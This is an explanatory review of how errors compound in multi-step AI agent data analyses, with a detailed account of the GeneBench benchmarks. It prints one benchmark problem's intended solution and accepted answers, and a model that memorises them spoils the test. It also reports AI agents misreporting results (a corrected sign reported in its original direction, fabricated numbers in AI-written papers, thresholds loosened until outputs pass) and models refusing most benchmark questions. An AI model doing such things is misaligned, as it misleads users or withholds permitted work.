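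The formula can also include repair. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent catches and fixes a share $d$ of these errors before moving on. An error then survives only if it occurs and escapes detection, a rule that *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies to teams of agents. The chance of a correct pipeline becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If 5% of steps go wrong and the agent fixes 80% of those errors, 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance that all ten steps are right is again about 90%. This assumes that checking never introduces errors. If the agent also breaks 2% of the steps that were right, nearly 3% of steps end up wrong and the chance drops to about 75%.

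In real pipelines, several steps often share a cause of error. An agent that misreads which genome release a study used may then choose the wrong index, annotation and gene names. When errors cluster like this, more runs are entirely correct than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, ten steps that are each right 95% of the time but always fail together give a correct pipeline 95% of the time. But clustering also makes checks less useful. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4%, but if both rely on the same misunderstanding, they can still miss 20%.

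### Steps that absorb or enlarge an error

The formula also assumes that every mistake ruins the final result, but some later steps limit the effect of earlier mistakes. If an agent counts one sample's reads twice, every count for that sample doubles. DESeq2's correction for sequencing depth, $s_j$, roughly doubles too, so the fold changes stay almost the same. The test does become slightly overconfident, because it treats the duplicated reads as new evidence. STAR can also align a read while ignoring an end that does not match the genome, which reduces the harm from leftover adapters.

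Other steps enlarge a mistake. If a step computes $f(x)$, a small error $\delta$ in its input becomes an error of about $f'(x)\,\delta$ in its output. The step amplifies the error if $|f'(x)|$ is above 1 and shrinks it if below 1, and these factors multiply along the chain. This approximation does not hold at a significance threshold, where a small error has no effect on a gene far from the cutoff but can change whether a gene close to it counts as significant.

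In the RNA-seq study, 800 of 20,000 genes are significant, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure puts the p-value cutoff at about $0.05 \times 800/20{,}000 = 0.002$. A gene with an average normalised count of 214 in patients and 100 in healthy people has a log2 fold change of 1.10. With a standard error of 0.35, its p-value is 0.0017, so it passes. If a different annotation assigns a few of its reads to a neighbouring gene and the patients' average falls to 206, the log2 fold change falls to 1.04, the p-value rises to 0.0029, and the gene drops off the list. The cutoff depends on how many genes pass, so if enough drop off, others will too, even though their own counts never changed.

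The pathway test adds a second threshold. In the earlier example of a 150-gene pathway, about eight of the 800 significant genes would fall in the pathway by chance. Finding 13 gives a p-value of about 0.04 before any adjustment for testing many pathways, and finding 12 gives about 0.08. A change of less than 4% in one borderline gene's count can therefore drop that gene from the significant list and remove "immune signalling" from the results. Gene set enrichment analysis avoids the first threshold because it uses the ranking of all genes, in which this gene would move only slightly.

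### Uncertainty that later steps never see

An RNA-seq pipeline starts with an error probability for every base in the sequencing reads and ends with a list of gene names. Many steps pass on only their best guess, so the next program treats a guess that was 60% likely the same as one that was 99.9% likely.

Suppose an agent analyses single-cell data and has to label a group of immune cells. The marker genes favour T cells with a probability of 60% and natural killer cells with 40%. If the group belongs with the T cells, the disease appears to change a certain gene's activity in T cells by 2.0 units. If it doesn't, the estimate is 0.5. The standard error is 0.3 either way. An agent that passes on only the label "T cells" will report 2.0 with a standard error of 0.3. Keeping both possibilities gives an average of 1.4, and the variance of the estimate $Y$, given the uncertain label $L$, is

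$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid L)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid L]) = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63$$

The standard error is then about 0.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the label, and the single best call discards all of it.

Some programs can carry this uncertainty forward by accepting probabilities directly. A genetic association test, for instance, can use the expected number of copies of a variant instead of the most likely number. Otherwise, the agent can draw many plausible versions of the uncertain result, run the later steps on each, and report the spread of the final results. Salmon supports this by producing repeated estimates of each transcript's abundance, which some statistical tests can use. Both methods account only for the alternatives that someone thought to include.

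An agent can also record its uncertainty in words for later steps to use. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state a confidence score and the reason for any doubt at every step, and kept both in memory. When confidence fell below a threshold, a second component made the agent reconsider the step using those reasons. On simulated household tasks, a standard agent's final confidence differed from its success rate by 0.31 on average. The memory alone, without the second component, reduced this calibration error to 0.11. In simulated online shopping, the error fell from 0.34 to 0.19.

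This may not work as well for data analysis, where the agent often gets no signal that a step has gone wrong. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT models on reproducing papers and found that the models' confidence scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so passing such scores along the chain would add little.

### Error rates on longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

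Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of mistakes rose, and larger models were no less prone to this effect. The reason may be that models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

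All of these models answered without reasoning first. When the team let Qwen3 models reason before each answer, the effect disappeared, even with a history that was entirely wrong. Reasoning also let models complete much longer chains in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps.

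*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) disputes that reasoning solves the problem. It found that reasoning models, like ordinary ones, were less likely to be right when more of their earlier output was wrong. However, the models made those earlier errors themselves, so the difficulty of the problem could explain both the early and the late errors. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which planted mistakes, is better evidence that early errors cause later ones, although it tested only one family of reasoning models in this way.

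*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a longer task can be harder from the start. In this study, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were identical. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. With gpt-oss-20b, a second open-weight model, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

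*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, found that success fell faster with task length than the product formula predicts. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but correlation alone would make entirely correct runs more common than the formula predicts. Part of the explanation may be that longer tasks have a higher error rate from the beginning. Consistent with this, the share of one model's attempts that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

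Zhao also found that the model's error rate returned to that of a short task when it received the correct value at step 24 and the remaining 24 steps as a new task. A researcher could similarly check the count table and then start the statistics in a fresh session, although this only helps if the table is right.

The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026), agents wrote code for 3D scenes in which each event had to trigger the next. When run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in Codex CLI, so the harness makes a difference here too.

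### Inherited errors

Some experiments separate new mistakes from inherited ones. In one 64-step run in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), the model first used a wrong value at step 14. By the end, 19 steps were wrong because the model had failed to supply the right value, and another 26 because they relied on an earlier wrong result. None of the errors was an arithmetic mistake. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models compute a standard checksum through 196 dependent tool calls, and traced each failed run to a single original error. Most of these errors occurred because the model lost track of the current values or its place in the sequence. Repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote could correct arithmetic slips but not these tracking errors.

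Data analysis has the same weakness. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often a result was wrong when an earlier result it depended on was wrong. For GPT-5.5 on LongDS, a benchmark of long data analyses, the gap was 55 percentage points. Difficult datasets probably explain part of this gap, because they cause errors at every stage. The team then added a second model that tracked the agent's intermediate results, checked them by running code, and could remove invalid ones. Accuracy rose from 47% to 54%, but the gap fell only to 51 points.

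An agent can also go wrong even when the correct intermediate result exists, for example by going back to an earlier version of a filtered table. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies this as a separate kind of error. In an RNA-seq analysis, the equivalent would be running statistical tests on a count table that still includes a failed sample the agent had already removed.

### Ord's half-life for agents

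METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and compared their success with how long each task took a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

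$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life. This is the product formula in continuous form, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It also predicts that an agent will reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought that the good fit suggested agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

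In February 2026 Ord withdrew his model of a constant failure rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Under a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, the risk of failure falls over time when $k$ is below 1 and rises when $k$ is above 1. The best-fitting $k$ was below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore seemed to become less likely to fail once they had survived the early part of a task.

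Zhao has since shown that the data can't support this conclusion, because differences between tasks produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It will complete 34% of one-hour tasks and 22% of two-hour tasks. With a single half-life, the rate would drop from 34% to 11%. The risk of failure therefore appears to fall over time even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original article. Zhao also examined METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, which contain more information, and found no evidence of a falling risk.

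A half-life therefore roughly summarizes how one agent performs on one collection of tasks. Using it to predict the failure rate of an RNA-seq pipeline would be a mistake, especially since human working time is a poor indicator of where the difficult choices are.

### Error in teams of agents

Splitting work between agents adds handovers, where one agent can catch another's error or pass it on. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, one agent distributed the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with direct discussion between agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark,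 using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated from the text of the traces how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents already failed 53% of the time. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. In the paper's statistical model, the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the model included other features of the designs.

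The type of task mattered more. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel. In a planning game where each move depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. An RNA-seq study has both kinds of work. Agents could check ten samples in parallel, but each step from counts to pathways depends on the one before it.

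A reviewing agent helps only if it disagrees with the other agents when they are wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent of a chain, and the others adopted it one after another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that groups of larger models correct one another less, because each model gives more persuasive reasons for its answer.

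### How often agents undo their own mistakes

Agents repair some of their own mistakes, although the most pessimistic reading of the product formula assumes they repair none. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 traces of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors and any recoveries, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in the desktop tasks and from 32.8% of 201 errors in the web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Newer models seem to recover more often, since the rate on desktop tasks was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

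Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps in tests of tool use. If we assume an error rate of 5% per step, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much repair helps at these recovery rates.

| Share of errors repaired | Ten steps all right | Twenty steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% |
| 18.7% (Qwen3-8B, tool use) | 66% | 44% |
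| 32.8% (web tasks) | 71% | 50% |
| 54.8% (desktop tasks) | 80% | 63% |
| 80% (assumed) | 90% | 82% |

Repairing only some of the errors in a run may not help much. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably caused both more errors and more failures, but the pattern fits the assumption that one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail.

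These recovery rates are probably too high for silent errors in bioinformatics. An agent that types a destination into the wrong box on a travel site can see on the next screen that something is wrong, but a wrong strand setting or a swapped label may give no visible sign. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and trying can make their answers worse.

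The average repair rate can therefore be high even when the dangerous errors remain. Suppose 4% of steps fail with an error message and another 1% fail silently, and the agent fixes all of the first kind and none of the second. It has repaired 80% of its errors, and a ten-step pipeline is right about 90% of the time. But the wrong results all come from silent errors, so getting better at fixing crashes would not prevent them.

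## How agents fare when each decision depends on the last

Most experiments on long chains use arithmetic or simple tool calls, so every step is the same kind of work. In a biological analysis, many steps are decisions, such as which samples to keep or which population to describe, and a wrong decision can make the later ones pointless. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) is designed to measure how agents handle such dependent decisions. OpenAI published the benchmark in April 2026, with 103 problems in genetics and related fields. A harder version with 129 problems, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), followed in June.

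### How the problems work

Each problem consists of a few data files and a short request. The request defines the estimand, the exact quantity the agent has to estimate, but contains no suggested method or warning about faults in the data. The agent works in a container without internet access. A program then compares the agent's answer with the correct one and gives no partial credit, so if a problem requires three numbers, all three must be close enough.

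Li and Ho measure the length of a problem in decision points. A decision point is a choice where a plausible wrong option changes the final answer and a careful analyst could find the right option from the files. Opening files and fine-tuning a parameter do not count, and several checks that serve one correction count as a single point. The problems have between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6.

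All the data are simulated, so the designers can plant faults and know what a correct analysis should find. They test each problem with ablations, leaving out or replacing one part of the correct analysis and confirming that the answer moves outside the accepted range. Small, reasonable differences, such as a slightly different quality cutoff, are supposed to leave the answer within that range.

For GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho removed three of the original problems because they had fatal flaws, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29. They also shifted some of the difficulty from messy data towards statistical reasoning.

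### The LDL-cholesterol problem

One GeneBench problem imitates part of a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests many genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. The trait here is LDL cholesterol, a common marker of heart risk, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The agent must name the variant with the strongest link to LDL, estimate how much each copy of it raises LDL, and estimate the average LDL. Both estimates must refer to the fasting LDL that all 520 people invited to the study would have without treatment.

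The main file gives the age, sex, weight and other details of these 520 people, along with a rough LDL reading from capillary blood, their use of statins (drugs that lower LDL), and how many copies of each of 60 variants they carry. It also has results from a more accurate fasting blood test, but only for the 235 people who came back to the clinic. A second file gives an earlier, untreated LDL measurement for 100 of those 235, and a third describes the variants.

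An agent that tests the fasting results directly will pick the right variant, number 42, but will estimate its effect at 4.56 mg/dL per copy, less than half the correct 9.96.

Statins lower LDL, so a treated person's fasting test understates what their LDL would be without the drug. Among the 100 people with an earlier measurement, the gap averaged 0.12 mg/dL in the third with the lowest prescription refill scores, 17.52 in the middle third and 37.31 in the top third. Adding a fixed amount to the LDL of everyone who reports taking a statin is therefore too crude. It also misses the roughly one third of statin users in the simulation who don't report the drug.

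The better method is regression calibration. The agent uses the 100 people to fit an equation that predicts untreated LDL, $U$, from the fasting result $L$, the refill score $R$ and the capillary reading $C$,

$$\hat U = a_0 + a_1 L + a_2 R + a_3 C$$

and then applies it to all 235 attendees. Adding age, sex, weight or reported statin use makes little difference. One 58-year-old statin user in the file has a capillary reading of 136.6 but a fasting result of only 98.4. In the simulation, statins lower LDL by about $16 + 24R$, which is 33 mg/dL at this person's refill score of 0.72, so their untreated LDL was probably around 132.

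People with high LDL were much more likely to come back to the clinic. Attendance was 76% in the fifth of people with the highest capillary readings and 15% in the lowest fifth, so untreated LDL averages 129.65 among attendees, compared with 123.09 for everyone invited. Selective attendance also makes the variant's effect on LDL look smaller. People without the variant tended to attend only if something else had raised their LDL, so the non-carriers who attended are closer to carriers in LDL than non-carriers overall. If the agent corrects for treatment but ignores attendance, it estimates the effect at 8.28.

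Inverse-probability weighting deals with this. The agent uses the data on all 520 people to estimate each person's chance of attending, $\pi_i$, and gives each attendee the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\bar A}{\pi_i}$$

where $\bar A$ is the overall attendance rate, 235/520 or 45%. An attendee with a 15% chance of coming gets a weight of 3, to stand in for similar people who stayed away. One with a 76% chance gets 0.6.

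Two of the 60 variants are corrupted copies of variant 42. For variant 18, the genotype is missing for attendees who carry no copies and have an above-median capillary reading. Their absence lowers the average LDL of the remaining non-carriers, which inflates the apparent effect to 13.23. The standard safeguard is to check the call rate, the share of people with a recorded genotype. It is 85% for variant 18, below the usual minimum of 95%.

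Variant 19 has no missing genotypes, but the data record some people with high readings and one copy as having two. The Hardy–Weinberg test can detect this kind of error. If a variant has frequency $q$ and people mate at random, the shares of people with no, one and two copies should be close to $(1-q)^2$, $2q(1-q)$ and $q^2$. Variant 19 departs from this pattern with a p-value of $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$, just below the cutoff of $10^{-6}$. Both faulty variants have a stronger statistical link with LDL than variant 42, so an agent that skips these checks and picks the variant with the strongest link will pick the wrong one.

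After all three corrections, the agent runs a weighted regression of predicted untreated LDL on each remaining variant. The correct answer is variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 and a mean of 123.09. The simulation used an effect of 10.8, but the data from these 520 people are not enough to recover that value exactly, so the grader uses the result of the correct analysis. To pass, the agent must report an effect within 0.40 of the correct answer and a mean within 1.00. The paper's appendix lists the results other analyses would give.

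| Analysis | Top variant | Effect per copy | Mean LDL | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 42 | 9.96 | 123.09 | yes |
| All corrections, simplest calibration | 42 | 10.20 | 123.69 | yes |
| Fasting results as they are | 42 | 4.56 | 110.48 | no |
| Fasting results, weighted | 42 | 6.70 | 109.18 | no |
| Add 30 for reported statin users | 42 | 4.77 | 123.12 | no |
| Add 30, weighted | 42 | 7.77 | 117.97 | no |
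| Calibrated, not weighted | 42 | 8.28 | 129.65 | no |
| Calibrated without refills, weighted | 42 | 9.28 | 122.84 | no |
| Capillary reading only, weighted | 42 | 13.14 | 123.45 | no |
| No adjustment for age, sex and so on in the final test | 42 | 10.63 | 123.09 | no |
| No checks on variants | 18 | 13.23 | 123.09 | no |
| Call rate check only | 19 | 9.30 | 123.09 | no |

Adding 30 to the LDL of reported statin users gives almost exactly the right mean, because two errors cancel. The correction is too small for many treated people, which lowers the mean, and the attendees have unusually high LDL, which raises it. The estimated effect is still wrong by half, but an agent that checked only the mean against a published figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

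But some of the margins are narrower than the design rules imply. The p-value for variant 42 implies a standard error of about 1 mg/dL, so a geneticist would read 9.28, 9.96 and 10.63 as the same finding, but the grader accepts only 9.96. An agent that used a Hardy–Weinberg cutoff of $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ would keep variant 19 and fail.

GPT-5.5 solved this problem in 42.4% of runs. The common mistakes were using a stand-in for untreated LDL and treating non-attendance as ordinary missing data. Agents less often failed to check the variants properly, probably because those checks are routine in any GWAS.

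### Pass rates

Each figure below is the average share of runs that passed at the model's best reported reasoning setting. The September scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

| Model | GeneBench, April 2026 | GeneBench-Pro, June 2026 | GeneBench-Pro, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 3.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% | – |
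| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 16.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 37.1% |

GPT-5.5 scored half as well on GeneBench-Pro as on GeneBench, so scores from the two benchmarks can't be compared directly. OpenAI also ran its models in a more expensive "Pro" configuration, which raised GPT-5.5's score to 33.2% on GeneBench and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 31.5% on GeneBench-Pro.

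GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 3.6 percentage points between June and September, and OpenAI does not explain why. In June, Sol attempted each problem about ten times, so chance variation between runs should move its average by only about one point. A change in the problems, the harness or the model itself seems a more likely cause. The fair comparison for GPT-6 Astra is therefore Sol's September score, which puts the improvement at 4.8 points instead of 8.4.

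In June, OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) predicted that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. A score of 37.1% in September makes that unlikely. OpenAI has since released two newer models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which may well score higher.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 28.7%, but its results varied widely between problems. It failed every run on 46% of the problems and solved 30% of them in at least half of its runs. Repeated runs would therefore help with only some problems, and a user with a new dataset would not know whether theirs was one of them.

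Performance also depends heavily on the amount of reasoning. The same model passed only 3.7% of the time with reasoning switched off, so a laboratory that uses a low reasoning setting to save money is unlikely to get the published score.

### Pass rates and the number of decisions

On GeneBench, problems with more decision points had lower pass rates. The rank correlation across the 103 problems was −0.22 (p = 0.027), averaged over all models and settings. The decline was steepest for the strongest models, because the weakest failed nearly every problem and their pass rates could not fall much further.

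This relationship is weak and would explain only about 5% of the variation in the ranking of problems. In the paper, GPT-5.5 solved a drug-response problem with six decision points in 75% of runs, and a problem on tumour DNA in blood with seven decision points in 50% of runs. But it never solved a prenatal screening problem with only four, so the kind of decision seems to matter more than the number.

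GPT-5.5's 25% pass rate on problems with a median of six decisions would imply a reliability of about 79% per decision under the product formula for chains of steps. That figure is easy to misuse, because the model always failed some problems and always solved others. The designers also assigned the decision counts. If the longer problems contain harder decisions, the pass rate would fall with length even if linking the decisions did not lower it.

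GeneBench-Pro can't settle this because Li and Ho no longer break down the results by number of decision points. They count the decision points but describe the counts as qualitative information. Their paper still discusses a mechanism "behind this scaling", though only the April results measured that scaling.

*OmicsBench* provides separate evidence from real data. Each task has a median of seven linked subtasks, which the agent receives one at a time in a single session. All 14 combinations of model and harness scored lower on subtasks that built on their own earlier answers than on subtasks that did not. Scores, measured from 0 to 1, also dropped by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first subtask and the second.

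The design does not show how much of this gap comes from inherited errors, because a pathway analysis that depends on a gene list may itself be harder than making the list. In a second mode, the agent learned when an answer had failed and could try twice more. This raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13, but the share of subtasks that reached the pass mark rose only from 15–24% to 22–34%. These gains are an upper limit on how much the agent corrected its mistakes, because an agent can loosen a threshold until its gene list passes without finding the mistake.

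### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read the reasoning that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reported and concluded that in most failures, the agent had noticed the relevant warning sign but did not change the analysis accordingly. They call this the gap between noticing and acting.

In one of their cases, the agent had to estimate how a person's genotype affects the share of tumour mutations caused by a family of enzymes called APOBEC. Some tumours contain dense local clusters of these mutations, which inflate the share, so the correct analysis removes them. GPT-5.4 tried removing them, saw that the estimate changed, and then put them back, writing, "I retained those clustered mutations in the primary estimate." GPT-5.5 identified the clusters and left them out.

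GPT-5.4's reason was that the request asked about the total share of these mutations, so this was arguably a wrong judgement rather than a failure to act. In a clearer case from another problem, a variant's effect had been recorded with the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 detected this and flipped the sign for its statistical model, but reported the original direction in its final answer. Someone who read only the answer would not have noticed anything wrong.

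The evidence for the gap consists of selected excerpts, and neither paper counts how often it occurs. Some excerpts also fit the description poorly. One GeneBench-Pro problem involved measuring a protein through six of its fragments. Two fragments responded differently from the others, and the correct analysis excludes them. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded them, while GPT-5.5 averaged all six. The GPT-5.5 excerpt doesn't mention the two odd fragments, so the agent may never have checked whether the fragments agreed. Lex Flagel, an outside expert who reviewed problems for OpenAI, likewise thought that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data, and told OpenAI that "they aren't cautious enough about data issues".

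If an agent fails to detect a fault, the user needs to add a check. If it detects the fault but carries on, the trace may already contain a warning, and the user needs to make sure that such warnings lead to action.

Telling agents in advance what should follow from a failed check may help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents proceed, change course or stop at set points in RNA-seq and GWAS analyses. One version of the instructions includes what should follow if a quality criterion fails, while the other gives only the thresholds. With the full instructions, GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped in 22 of 24 cases and never stopped an analysis that should have continued.

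In a direct comparison that pools the first attempts of GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-5.6 models, the agents stopped correctly in 20 of 24 cases when the consequences were stated and in 17 of 24 when they were not. They handled all the RNA-seq cases correctly either way. In GWAS cases that involved population structure (differences in ancestry that can produce false associations), correct stops fell from four out of six to none. These numbers are far too small to give a rate, but they suggest that a known threshold is not always enough to make an agent stop.

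One of the RNA-seq traps resembles the batch problem in the mouse ENCODE study. The experiment starts with a balanced plan, but some samples fail, leaving all of one group in one batch and all of the other group in another. The agents made the right decision in all nine attempts at this trap. They also did so in all nine attempts at another trap, in which the analysis produced a convincing list of 40 genes that a separate laboratory test did not confirm. Agents can therefore act on serious warnings when the instructions tell them to look for a reason to stop. GeneBench problems always have a recoverable answer, so an agent never earns credit there for saying that the data can't answer the question.

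Agents also lose accuracy when they choose the right tool but use it badly. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which tests the analysis of DNA from disease-causing organisms, agents almost always chose suitable tools but then used the wrong reference data, thresholds or normalisation.

### Short tasks and long ones

Agents do much better when somebody has already made most of the decisions. Nair and colleagues (2026), who built the CompBioBench benchmark, titled their paper *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*. In such a problem, the agent receives a dataset and one specific question whose answer a grader can check. SpatialBench contains the same kind of question about spatial data, which record where in a tissue each gene is active, and scBench contains them about single-cell data. According to Li and Ho, such benchmarks are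 increasingly saturated.

Current agents do poorly on long tasks. The best model in BixBench3 got fewer than half of the required files right, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed most of the tasks in scBench-Long, the successor to scBench. SpatialBench-Long, from the same group, applies this approach to spatial biology, with tasks in which an agent must recover a study's claim from the study's data.

Papers apply these labels inconsistently. *OmicsBench* lists BixBench, a 2025 benchmark of analyses in computational biology, among the long tasks, whereas Li and Ho group it with the narrow ones. The benchmarks also differ in data, grading and amount of guidance, so the gap in scores between a short and a long benchmark does not measure the effect of length alone.

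The difference still helps in deciding what to delegate. An agent will probably give a correct answer to a well-scoped question such as "Which of these 60 variants fail a 95% call rate?" The LDL problem contains that question and several others, and the hard part is realising that they need asking. A researcher who splits an analysis into specific questions has already decided what to ask, which is likely to help the agent more than making each task shorter.

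### Specialist tools, OpenAI's role and defensible alternatives

The GeneBench problems involve little of the software used in most bioinformatics pipelines. In April, the container held only general Python libraries. By June it also had standard genomics programs, including PLINK and DESeq2, but the designers made sure that the problems do not depend on them. The problems don't test whether an agent can align reads, match a genome to its annotation or find the right strand setting. The scores therefore measure statistical judgement and don't estimate how often an agent will get an RNA-seq study right from start to finish. Such a study involves the same kinds of decisions, but errors from those earlier steps can also affect the result.

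OpenAI's involvement is a more serious concern, since the company built the benchmark, ran the models and sells the ones that came first. It also used its own models to test and harden the problems. OpenAI suspected that this would put GPT models at a disadvantage, because the designers would keep the problems those models failed. But it could also favor them, because the designers could see in a GPT model's trace when it had misread a request, and then fix the wording. Models from other companies did not get this benefit in the process OpenAI describes.

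The comparison with other companies is also patchy. The April paper left out Anthropic's models because of restrictions in their terms of service. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 but scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol. The September table has no GeneBench-Pro score for any outside model, and OpenAI says that Anthropic's Claude Fable models refused most of the questions. Claude Opus 5 came first on OmicsBench, a benchmark built by researchers at the University of Michigan and the company AfterQuery. GeneBench-Pro's ranking of companies is therefore less certain than its general finding that all agents fail often.

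People outside OpenAI have been able to check some of the problems. OpenAI has published ten in full and given 50 others to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Those 50 are harder than average, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed them 16.3% of the time in OpenAI's own runs. Eleven outside experts, who had full access to the intended solutions, also reviewed 82 of the 129 problems.

Li and Ho raise an objection to other long benchmarks. Real data often allow several defensible choices at each step, and the published study made only one of them. Suppose that at every step a competent analyst has a 20% chance of making a different but equally good choice, and the grader rejects the resulting answer. The pass rate of an agent that made no mistakes would then fall with task length, from 51% on three-step tasks to 26% on six-step tasks.

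This could explain part of the decline on benchmarks built from published studies, including OmicsBench. The problem should be smaller on OmicsBench because its graders allow for different gene names and small numerical differences, and its subtasks state many of the criteria. It is unlikely to explain the whole decline there, because many of the failures involved agents that ignored a stated criterion.

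The outside reviews show that simulation did not fully free GeneBench from this objection, as it was meant to. In one problem about the ancestry of a population, the grader would have rejected a reasonable method that carried uncertainty forward. In another, the reference solution was presented as a standard method for genetic correlation but implemented it incorrectly, so an agent that used the real method could have failed. The designers corrected these faults before the June tests, but most of the problems came from the April set, so some answers marked as failures in April were probably correct.

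The 47 problems without an outside review might contain similar faults. If they caused many failures, pass rates should be lower there, but they are higher, at 34.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol compared with 25.7% on the reviewed problems. This is only mild reassurance because OpenAI did not choose the reviewed problems at random.

The reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, but neither paper reports how often experts reach the accepted answer when they see only the request and the files. That is the most useful missing information. If independent geneticists agreed on 9.96 for the LDL problem, the failures would clearly be due to the agents, but if a third of them reported 9.28 or 10.63, the benchmark would be marking some acceptable work as wrong.

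## From computed output to written conclusion

An agent that gets every step right still has to turn its tables into sentences. In the RNA-seq study, the last table might list a pathway called "immune signalling" with an adjusted p-value of 0.03. The text can misstate the value, for example as 0.003. It can give the right value but claim that immune signalling causes the disease, when the patients' immune cells may only be reacting to it. Or it can omit that the agent tried five pathway databases and got this result from only one. Any reader can find the wrong number by comparing the text with the table, but spotting the unsupported causal claim takes some knowledge of biology. The results from the other four databases appear only in the trace, if at all.

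### Numbers that do not match the output

In the eye study, the numbers in the agent's summaries nearly always matched its logs. Systems that write whole papers have done worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Beel and colleagues in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. *FARS* (2026) describes one such system. Human reviewers compared the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. They noted fabricated results 21 times and judged 16 of these to be breaches of integrity.

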